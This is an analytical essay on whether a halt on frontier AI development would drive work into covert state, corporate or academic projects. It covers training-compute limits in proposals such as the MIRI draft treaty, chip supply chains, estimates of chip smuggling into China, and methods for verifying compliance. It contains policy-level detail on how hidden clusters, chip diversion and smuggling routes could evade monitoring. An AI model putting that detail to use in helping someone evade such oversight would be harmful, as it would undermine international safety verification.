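# Covert AI development under a pause or prohibition

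## The claim that a halt would push AI development into secrecy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop these companies from going further. They most fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work and that nobody may be able to control. A halt is a pause or prohibition, by treaty or law, on AI development above a stated limit.

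A common objection to a halt is that AI development would continue in secret. Today's leading developers have known addresses, paying customers and outside critics. According to the objection, if the law stops them, secret state laboratories, military units or criminal groups will take over, with less oversight than the companies have now. How likely this is depends a good deal on what AI development physically requires.

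### What frontier training needs

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training is the computation that produces or improves them. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. The weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in FLOP. They rate a chip or a cluster of chips in operations per second (FLOP/s). The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s; an H100-equivalent is that much capacity from any make of chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, estimates that 16 H100s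 running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format would need about a week for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24. Frontier developers want more than 10^24 operations in less time than that, so they use thousands of chips.

Those chips need electricity and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts day and night, or roughly a kilowatt per chip.

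A developer also needs data, methods and people. Methods come from experiments, many of them small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large models, and finding out which ones still work takes much more computing power. Scher guesses that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills. That number may soon matter less, because Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

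Most proposed halts would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing models. Training and inference run on the same hardware, so a halt of this sort would leave in place many machines that could be used to violate it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival powers, a developer can move chips among serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research. Some technical differences between training and inference do help inspectors. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than inference did, and Scher and colleagues suggest slow cabling as one way to restrict a data center to inference.

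### What counts as a covert project

A covert project is AI development that violates a halt and that its owners hide from the halt's enforcers. Several other things look similar but raise different problems.

A government laboratory that trains classified models before a halt is secret but lawful, and so is one that stays below the limit afterwards. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, though they expected this might change as governments realized what was at stake. Such a laboratory can become a covert project on the day a halt takes effect if it continues training above the limit and does not declare itself.

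If negotiators write a national-security exception into a halt, a military program that uses it breaks no rule, even if it is secret. The program could be as dangerous as any covert project, but the problem would be the agreement's text, which better detection could not fix. The MIRI draft's examples of exceptions are civilian, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The draft does let sensitive facilities give foreign inspectors less access and rely more on automated monitoring.

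A country outside the agreement that builds frontier AI openly is also a separate case, because responding to it doesn't require detecting hidden work. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO members and China sign and that some weaker states stay out. Scher and colleagues list such holdouts and covert state-backed projects as two ways their agreement might fail, each with its own remedies. For holdouts, they propose export controls on chips, then sanctions, and sabotage or force as a last resort. MIRI argues elsewhere that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could manage without universal membership.

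A project can be covert even when its hardware is in plain view. A team in a country with a halt might rent machines in a country without one, which would make the project covert if the halt applies to the people themselves. Scher considers three kinds of violator: states with good security and perhaps secret data centers, established AI companies that inspectors already know, and rogue academics with few resources and strong convictions.

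### The objection in six premises

Stated in full, the objection makes six claims:

1. A halt moves frontier development into secrecy instead of ending it.
2. A secret project can get enough AI chips.
3. It can hide those chips, along with the buildings and electricity they need.
4. It can keep its people silent.
5. With the computing power it has hidden, it can reach dangerous capabilities.
6. The expected harm from such projects exceeds the expected harm of continued open development.

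Later sections test these claims. Claims 2 to 5 must all hold for the same project, but what makes one more likely to hold can make another less likely. More chips make a project more dangerous but easier to detect, and a larger staff gets more done but includes more people who might talk. Showing that one group could hide 100 chips and another could build something terrible with 100,000 therefore does little to support the objection.

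Claims 1 and 6 both compare a halt with no halt. If a state would have run its secret project anyway, the halt did not create the project, though it may have changed how far ahead of everyone else the project gets. The harm from covert projects counts decisively against a halt only if it outweighs the harm the halt prevents, so assessing a halt requires estimating the danger of both secret work and the open race.

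The weaker claim that some AI development would continue in secret during a halt requires far less than all six. It may well be true, but such a halt could still be better than none.

### Who has argued it, and the campaigners' reply

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this objection in a 2023 essay, "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", part of an online debate among people who nearly all thought AI dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, places Belrose in the camp that wanted no pause at all and reproduces the essay's list of predicted effects. The first is illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries, which would train models remotely on hardware elsewhere and would "presumably put much less emphasis on safety" than legal ones. Belrose also expected the least safety-minded researchers to join laboratories based in countries without a pause,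 perhaps remotely, and enforcement to get harder every year as hardware became smaller and cheaper.

These are forecasts, and Belrose gave no estimate of how much computing an illegal laboratory could rent or how long it would last. Most of them also assume that important countries stay outside the halt. If a halt covered every country with large data centers, inspectors would also be watching the rented hardware. Belrose also raised the possibility that a government signs and then cheats, which is the relevant risk for a broad treaty. Gan gets a similar result from a formal model in which both powers gain from mutual restraint but each still has an incentive to advance in secret. Because the model's payoffs are assumed, it illustrates that incentive but does not measure its strength.

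The argument is still current. In June 2026, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) repeated the group's earlier claim that a moratorium works only if every government and every firm in the computer industry abides by it, and that not all of them want to. Requiring every firm to comply seems too strong, because a firm with a dozen chips cannot train a frontier model by present methods.

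PauseAI, a group that campaigns publicly for a pause, concedes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that AI development "might go underground". It accepts that a rogue state might build in secret because the benefits are so large, and that the first superintelligence might then belong to a government that refuses to cooperate. It proposes tracking chip sales and an international treaty enforced first by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, by military intervention. The group thinks large training sites would be hard to hide because they use so much energy and need distinctive buildings. It adds that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply of chips, and that a ban would remove the business motive for most would-be violators.

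Those are sensible points about very large projects in countries that import their chips. They apply less to a covert project run by a supplier country, or to one that uses chips bought years before the treaty. A project might also break the rules without being very large, depending on where the rules set the limit.

### The MIRI draft and its limits

The main example of a halt used below is the draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. Finke and Scher both base their analyses on it. *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026 and offers as a recommendation, describes a different design. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040, with a pause that begins when AI reaches the level of top human experts. The MIRI draft would use numerical limits to stop development much earlier.

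It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, since the weights of many strong models are already public and nobody can recall them. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to inspection, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted.

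Owners of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares it to what a well-funded university laboratory has. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that MIRI has since added a memory limit to the definition to catch distributed training, in which many sites train one model together over ordinary network links. States would get 120 days to find and register these clusters. After that, chips that inspectors have been told about would count as declared computing, and the rest as undeclared computing. Moving chips from legal or monitored channels into hidden ones is called diversion.

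An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sits at the top and acts by consensus. A technical body below it tracks chips and adjusts the limits. Verification, or how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping the rules, would rely partly on this body and partly on spying by the two powers. The draft protects national technical means, the satellites and signals interception that a state can use without the other side's consent. It also provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request.

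Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. So they propose limiting the computation used in training, and they set the limit low because nobody knows how much is dangerous. Some existing models had already exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and by MIRI's count around 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

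Other proposals are looser. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the figures from four of them: the MIRI draft, a compute-governance plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table adds PauseAI's limit and a rough estimate of how many H100 chips would reach each ban's threshold in 100 days. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 performs about 8.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A project that ran for longer would need fewer chips.

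| Proposal | Training banned above | Monitoring or licensing from | H100-equivalents to reach the ban in 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 120 | 0.12 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none stated | 1,200 | 1.2 MW |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP | none stated | 1,200 | 1.2 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 120,000 | 120 MW |
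| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 120,000 | 120 MW |

Lowering the limit a thousandfold makes the smallest violation that inspectors have to find a thousand times smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is difficult to conceal, while 100 of them fit in a 12-meter container that is unremarkable from outside. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, call 1,000 unclear, and think that below 100 the search may become quite difficult. PauseAI's remark about immense energy use and custom buildings fits a violation of the 10^27 limits well, but it describes the smallest violation of PauseAI's own limit rather poorly.

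Enforcing any of these limits means monitoring known chips, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden chips fails first as the limit is lowered. Inspectors can monitor a known chip as closely in a small cluster as in a large one, and a few factories make nearly all new chips. But hidden chips are harder to find at smaller sites, because a larger number of ordinary buildings resemble them.

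A secret run of 10^27 FLOP needs the same chips and power under every one of these proposals, so a strict limit does not help cheats. A low limit does add a large class of small violations. Inspectors would miss many of them, but with the methods of 2025, most would produce nothing worse than models already in public use. Scher and colleagues deliberately left a gap between the smallest illegal run and the smallest dangerous one as a safety margin.

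That margin shrinks with algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Finke notes that a cap on computation does not stop AI from improving through better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues use the historical trend, in which the computation required for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP at the start of a halt would take 10^24 a little over six years later, and a project that once needed 120,000 chips could use 120. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

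## Whether a halt would create secret projects that would not otherwise exist

One way to estimate a halt's effect is to compare what the same people, money and chips would do with and without it. A few companies do most frontier work today as ordinary business. Under a halt, some of that work would stop and the researchers would find other jobs, some would continue in secret, and some would move to a body outside the halt's reach, such as an exempted military laboratory or a company in a country that did not sign. Only the work that continued in secret would count as covert projects, and the halt would not have caused any that would have been secret without it.

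A hypothetical example shows why these effects should be considered separately. Suppose the world puts 100 units of effort into frontier AI, 98 of them in companies and 2 in classified state programs. After a halt, 90 units stop, 4 move to exempted or foreign bodies, and 6 are in secret projects. Secret effort has tripled, so the halt did create some, as the objection claims, but total effort has fallen by 90%.

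The answer also depends on who runs the project. Scher divides violators into states, known companies and rogue researchers. The threat of prison will worry a company's engineers much more than it will worry an intelligence agency.

### Bostrom's list and the reply to it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. Many are unrelated to secrecy, such as a pause coming too early and discrediting later pauses, or becoming a permanent ban.

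Three items concern secrecy or something close to it. Development might continue elsewhere, underground or among less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might push work from the civilian sector into the military. Some parties to an international agreement might cheat, driving development into covert programs. A fourth item concerns states' motives. Campaigning for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and so intensify competition between governments.

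The first of these dangers could apply to any of Scher's violators, while the exemption and the cheating concern states. Bostrom calls the dangers "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. The list does not depend on the paper's main argument, which is that superintelligence could add so much to the lives of people now alive that even a high risk of catastrophe may be worth taking.

Bostrom partly accepts the objection that these items describe badly designed or failed pauses, which nobody is proposing. He grants that an international prohibition on all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid the militarization that national exemptions encourage. But he argues that tight global enforcement would make the ban likelier to become permanent, and might eventually lead to a kind of global totalitarian system. If enforcement is loose, he expects AI development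 to continue only in the least cooperative states and in the covert programs of signatories that cheat.

The reply works well against the exemption, which negotiators can leave out. It works less well against cheating, because negotiators can make cheating harder or less attractive but can't decide whether a signatory will try it. Saying that a halt with many cheats is not a real halt doesn't help much either, because people deciding whether to support a halt have to judge the one they are likely to get.

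### When the military is exempt

If a halt binds only companies, military development stays legal. A defense ministry could hire the researchers the halt had left without work, take over unused chips and train any model it wanted. By the test above, the halt would have caused much of this work, since many of the people doing it would otherwise have stayed at their companies. The objection is therefore right about the effect in this case, but the remedy is to extend the halt to the military rather than improve detection.

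Legislators do write such exemptions. The EU's AI Act regulates AI without halting it, and its Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). A voluntary pause would leave governments even freer, because an agreement among companies would not bind an army. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic urged the leading laboratories to consider a coordinated pause of this kind, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*.

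A September 2026 US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to every "person or entity" and mentions no military exemption, but it does not specify whether federal agencies count as entities. If agencies do not count, a classified government program would be lawful under the bill.

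It is easy to draft a halt without an exemption for government programs, but hard to get governments to agree to it. The lawyer Katherine Forrest (2026) quotes a US national security memorandum of June 2026, which makes it policy to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications". A government with that policy will not readily give up its own programs, even if it agrees to restrain its companies. A treaty between rivals gives them some reason to forgo the exemption, because any exemption the United States claimed for its military would presumably be open to China's as well.

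### How much work would stop

Under a halt, companies would lose most of their reasons to develop AI. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and firms the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) gave the bill poor odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, but the bill's penalties suggest what a serious halt might threaten. Some researchers would not need threats to comply. Fortune quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill, though a few people who volunteer their views are poor evidence of what their colleagues think.

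A secret project would also be hard to fund. A company normally recovers the cost of a model by selling access to it, and it can't sell a prohibited model to the public without revealing that the model exists. It might still use the model internally, say to improve its legal products, but that would be worth much less than selling access openly. Investors would have to accept the risk of prosecution along with the smaller return.

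Scher expects criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment to reduce total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its level before the agreement. Scher calls this estimate speculative and sensitive to whether people find the enforcement credible. It is weak evidence because it is based on general reasoning about deterrence, with no calculation. It also covers all remaining frontier research, with no separate figure for secret work.

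If 20,000 people do this research today, a reduction of 90 to 99 percent would still leave the equivalent of 200 to 2,000. They might achieve very little if they were scattered among small groups that can't publish, but 2,000 of them in one well-funded state laboratory would be a formidable team.

How much a halt would slow algorithmic progress depends on how progress responds to research effort. At the historical rate, the computation needed for a given capability falls a thousandfold in a little over six years. If progress is proportional to effort, the same reduction would take about 63 years with 10% of the effort. This probably overstates the slowdown, since researchers often duplicate each other's work and the most committed are the most likely to continue. If progress is proportional to the square root of effort, the reduction would take about 20 years with 10% of the effort and 63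 years with 1%. These figures are illustrations, but they suggest that a halt could slow research a great deal even if quite a few people ignored it.

All of this assumes that people do the research. Scher argues that once AI systems can do most of it, a violator needs only computing power and the weights of a capable enough model. Criminal penalties, which can deter researchers from joining a covert project, have no such effect on a copied model. Scher also doesn't think that corporate security would keep well-resourced states from stealing the weights.

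The effect of a halt on covert projects therefore depends on when it begins. Bostrom recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. Pausing then may help safety testing, because researchers could study the actual system. But it is a bad time to stop if the aim is to prevent covert projects, because violators might by then have AI that can replace the scarce experts whom the law deters.

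A halt in one country also gives companies a reason to move staff and computing abroad, where they could work openly. Sanders and Casar try to deal with this by committing the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. Under a national halt, relocation is likely to be a larger problem than secret work until such agreements exist, because a company that can move legally has little reason to risk prison at home.

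A halt would most clearly create new secret projects among rogue researchers. Small experiments that are legal today could become crimes, and people who now publish their results would have to hide their work or stop. Scher regards a cluster of around 8 H100-equivalents as effectively undetectable, so some of these people would surely avoid detection.

Scher expects academics working in secret to progress either slowly, with contributions from many people, or by discovering a new approach to AI, if they progress at all. Secrecy would slow the first route further, because groups that can't read each other's results have to rediscover them. Some academics might publish anyway out of conviction, which would make them much easier to catch. Criminal groups have a profit motive that academics may lack, but they would also be recruiting from a small pool of experts.

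### Whether states would go secret

The threat of prison or lost customers would hardly deter a state that authorizes its own program. Governments have classified research budgets and experience in keeping military work secret, and they don't need to sell the result. They could also spend far more than any rogue researcher could. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, scale earlier national projects to the size of today's American economy. The Manhattan Project at its peak took 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and the Apollo program took 0.8%, equivalent to about $244 billion.

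Berg and Ho estimate that with spending of that order, the United States could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, around 500 times the largest run known when they wrote in July 2025. The project would pool the country's private AI chips, about 27 million H100-equivalents, and draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They don't specify how secret the project would be, and they assume ample political support. Under a halt, a government would have to do without most of those chips or take them from companies while inspectors watched. The budget shows that a state could afford a huge project, but not that it could run one covertly.

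The same evidence also shows that states want such projects even without a halt. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two presidential directives from June 2026, both with the stated aim of speeding up the adoption of advanced AI. One is the memorandum that Forrest quotes. The Pentagon already has a classified AI workload, and The Next Web reports that about 90% of that workload had been moved away from Anthropic by September 2026.

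The strategic value of AI is therefore a weak argument for the first premise, because the more a state wants secret military AI, the more likely it is to build some with or without a halt. Bostrom's fourth worry also seems dated, at least for the United States, whose government has little need for campaigners to point out that AI matters strategically.

Bostrom describes cheating as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the deal whatever the other side does. Without a deal, two powers with those incentives would race openly. A signatory that cheats is therefore often hiding work it would otherwise have done in public, and probably doing less of it, because hiding takes resources. In such cases the halt makes the project secret but doesn't increase the total amount of AI development.

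Still, a halt would change some of a state's reasons for starting a secret project. A military that relies on companies' models would have to keep using old ones or train its own. A secret lead would be worth more once everyone else had stopped, which is the temptation in Gan's model of two rival powers. On the other hand, a government that believes its rival has stopped has less to fear from stopping too. Which motives prevail depends a lot on how well each side can check whether the other has stopped.

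At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2023, Senator Mike Rounds asked about a recent open letter calling for a pause. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, answered that a verifiable international agreement would be "close to impossible" to broker. Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Josh Lospinoso of Shift5, both firms that sell to the military, argued that a pause would give America's adversaries the advantage. They were mainly worried about rivals that would never join a halt. Matheny's doubt applies more directly to covert projects, because it concerns whether anyone could verify that states that had agreed to stop had done so.

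RAND researchers have since become more hopeful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. It describes six largely independent methods. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

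The hardware methods still need substantial research, and until that research succeeds, a determined state could probably get around them. The methods that depend on people could start much sooner, but it is uncertain how well they would work. This is a real change from Matheny's answer, though it offers little reassurance about projects with only a few hundred chips.

Baker and colleagues also point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same. A government that signs despite such distrust might keep a secret program as insurance. That program might not exist without the halt, and good verification would remove much of the reason for it. But a government that wants superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals would not stop just because it knew they had, and knowing this might even encourage it. Restraining it would depend on denying it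 chips or convincing it that inspectors would find any it had.

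## How many AI chips a secret project could obtain

Chips are easier to count than anything else a covert project needs. Each one comes from one of a small number of factories, can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and can only be in one place at a time. Inspectors can't inventory researchers' ideas, and someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Estimating how many chips a project could obtain therefore starts with how many exist and who has them.

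### A few factories and many buyers

The leading American designers of AI chips are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures their chips, printing the circuits on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines for this step. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it in quantity. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a single package. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes wafers, memory and packaging as the main production bottlenecks, all in tight supply since 2023. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of advanced processors, and think that only two or three plants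 can run the process used for most AI chips.

With so few plants, inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would, for now, keep new chips away from a covert project, because governments could halt all production if the tracking failed. They also judge that a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. That argument is weaker if the limit falls so low that cruder chips become useful. Even then, they expect a secret factory for those chips to be easier to find than the small data centers it would supply.

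China is the main exception, because it has its own chip designer, Huawei, and its own manufacturer, SMIC. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates from the chips' rated speeds that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China by April 2026. The chips may be slower in practice, and Huawei gained its lead while Nvidia's official exports were paused.

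Huawei's production has also relied on foreign parts. *The H20 Problem*, by the American think tank IFP, reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into finished chips) from TSMC. Huawei also stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory because American plans to restrict it leaked nearly six months before they took effect.

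A halt that included China would need foreign inspectors inside Chinese factories, where the state might be willing and able to set chips aside before anyone counted them. MIRI researchers suggest cameras and spot checks, with inspectors comparing the number of components at each stage and confirming the disposal of defective ones. These checks would probably catch large losses from the production line, but they would not cover chips made before the inspectors arrived.

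Even outside China, the supply chain is concentrated only until a finished chip leaves TSMC. Server builders, distributors and cloud companies then handle the chip on the way to its final owner, and most of the known diversion has happened at this stage.

### Chips already in the world

Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, based on Epoch AI's data. They call the units chips, but their totals match Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, which are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to specific companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold more than 70% of the world's total, and Google alone has about 5 million. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

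This tracing is statistical. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales from the chip companies' revenue, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. This gives a rough figure for how many chips a buyer such as Microsoft has bought, but no serial numbers and usually no locations. The separate search for large data centers had located only about 15% of the world's stock of AI chips. Inspectors with access to Nvidia's sales records could do much better, and a serious halt would presumably give them that access.

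Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose because they don't calculate how far the remainder would shrink. It also holds only if the owners of the other chips are honest. A government running its own covert project could take chips from companies known to own them, and the US government would have access to most of the world's chips this way. But inspectors would ask those companies to produce their chips, and the government would need to account for any that were missing.

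An estimate of a million chips is far too high for most other violators. Chips without a known owner probably belong to many small cloud companies, universities and ordinary businesses, most of which would register them if the law required it. A covert project would have to find owners who were unwilling to register and buy their chips, or be such an owner itself.

A project could try to use large numbers of consumer chips, such as those in gaming computers, instead of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that this would be very uneconomical, because delays in moving data and limited memory make small chips much less useful than their rated speed suggests. A MIRI researcher adds that anyone buying and modifying so many gaming chips would very likely attract attention.

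### What smugglers have managed

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling since then is the best available evidence of how many chips determined buyers can get when a government tries to stop them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which is roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Most of these chips arrived in 2025, when the median estimate was 480,000, up from 159,000 in 2024.

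Epoch AI reached these figures by estimating the same flow in two ways. For the export-side estimate, researchers added up twelve alleged cases of diversion from indictments and journalism, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the China-side estimate, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each sold per year, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave about 700,000. They combined the two estimates to produce the published range, giving more weight to the export side because indictments include specific quantities.

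The most important input on the export side is the share of smuggling that journalists and prosecutors uncover. Epoch AI puts it between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, and chose these values partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The evidence doesn't rule out either end of that range.

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one case, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China, though it also alleges that most of the front company's orders did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's own catalog of Megaspeed's sites accounted for about 86,000 of them. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China,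 but the evidence for that is weaker, and Epoch AI's model allows for none having gone there.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The median estimate was 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims about their stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers thought the data were probably unreliable.

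Epoch AI's figure for 2024 is similar to the CNAS figure, but Epoch AI took its assumptions about the number and size of Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. The newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. All three estimates could therefore share the same error.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions instead. In government records covering about six months, it found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million. At the price the universities paid, these shipments would contain a few hundred chips.

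The C4ADS figures are a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's estimate, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the true volume. They are good evidence that several routes were open, including to buyers linked to China's defense industry, but they provide little evidence on whether the total is nearer 300,000 or 1.6 million.

Governments sometimes find smuggled chips without knowing how they were obtained. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) reports an American official's claim that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a data center in Inner Mongolia full of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's latest at the time. The United States was reportedly unsure how DeepSeek had got them. If the claim is right, export controls failed to keep the chips from DeepSeek, but intelligence work later located them.

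### Do the leaks show that control is impossible?

The smuggling of hundreds of thousands of AI chips casts serious doubt on whether a halt could deny chips to a covert project. The United States tried to keep advanced chips from China, but China may have acquired a third of its computing power through smuggling. The smugglers were mostly private companies seeking profit. A state that wanted chips for a secret program could offer them protection as well as money, and if it had chip factories on its territory, it could take some of their output.

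American export controls did very little to track chips after they were sold. According to FDD (2026), an American policy institute, Commerce Department guidance issued in June 2026 did not mention any duty for chip producers to make sure their orders did not go to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. The same guidance let companies keep using restricted equipment they had bought without a license.

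The office responsible for enforcement was also small, with about $55 million a year to enforce export controls of every kind. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases alone. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so smugglers only had to get past foreign authorities and could then advertise openly.

CNAS and C4ADS conclude that governments should track chips after they are sold. CNAS proposes that companies notify the government whenever a restricted chip crosses a border or changes hands, and that chips carry software that lets owners prove the chips are not in China. These measures would make it harder for a cloud company to buy thousands of chips and quietly pass them on. Comparing Megaspeed's imports with its installed machines exposed the discrepancy in that case. Under a halt, inspectors could make the same comparison for every large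 buyer and seal or seize any chips the company couldn't explain.

The second interpretation fits new chips better. A system in which inspectors follow each chip from TSMC to its final rack would very likely lose fewer than one that mostly trusted the buyer. Past leaks would still matter a great deal, however good the new system is, because some chips would already be in China or have unknown owners when a halt began. Tracking also depends on cooperation from the importing state. China never cooperated with export controls, and it would cooperate with a treaty only if its government wasn't the one cheating.

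A government would still have to collect smuggled chips from the companies that bought them before a covert project could use them. Epoch AI quotes one seller whose customers ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and such orders went to many different companies. The government would have to buy or confiscate the chips and move them to one or more secret sites, and people involved in each step might talk. Some of the chips would already be in data centers that foreign intelligence agencies watch.

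### Forecasts for a halt

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate what a state could hide from rivals who were monitoring it. The agreement in its scenario *AI 2040*, which the project calls Plan A, puts both American and Chinese auditors in chip factories and has each country move its existing chips into data centers that the other can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and that inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC.

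The project assumes that both sides are competent and that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The Astral Codex Ten essay puts the share of chips that inspectors would find at 98.5%, which leaves 1.5% hidden. That is just above the project's range, so it is better read as a pessimistic case than as the expected one.

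The median estimate for the covert project is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. In the scenario, the world's stock grows from 20 million H100-equivalents at present to about 200 million by the start of 2029, so the project would have about 0.75% of the 2029 total. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has around 500,000.

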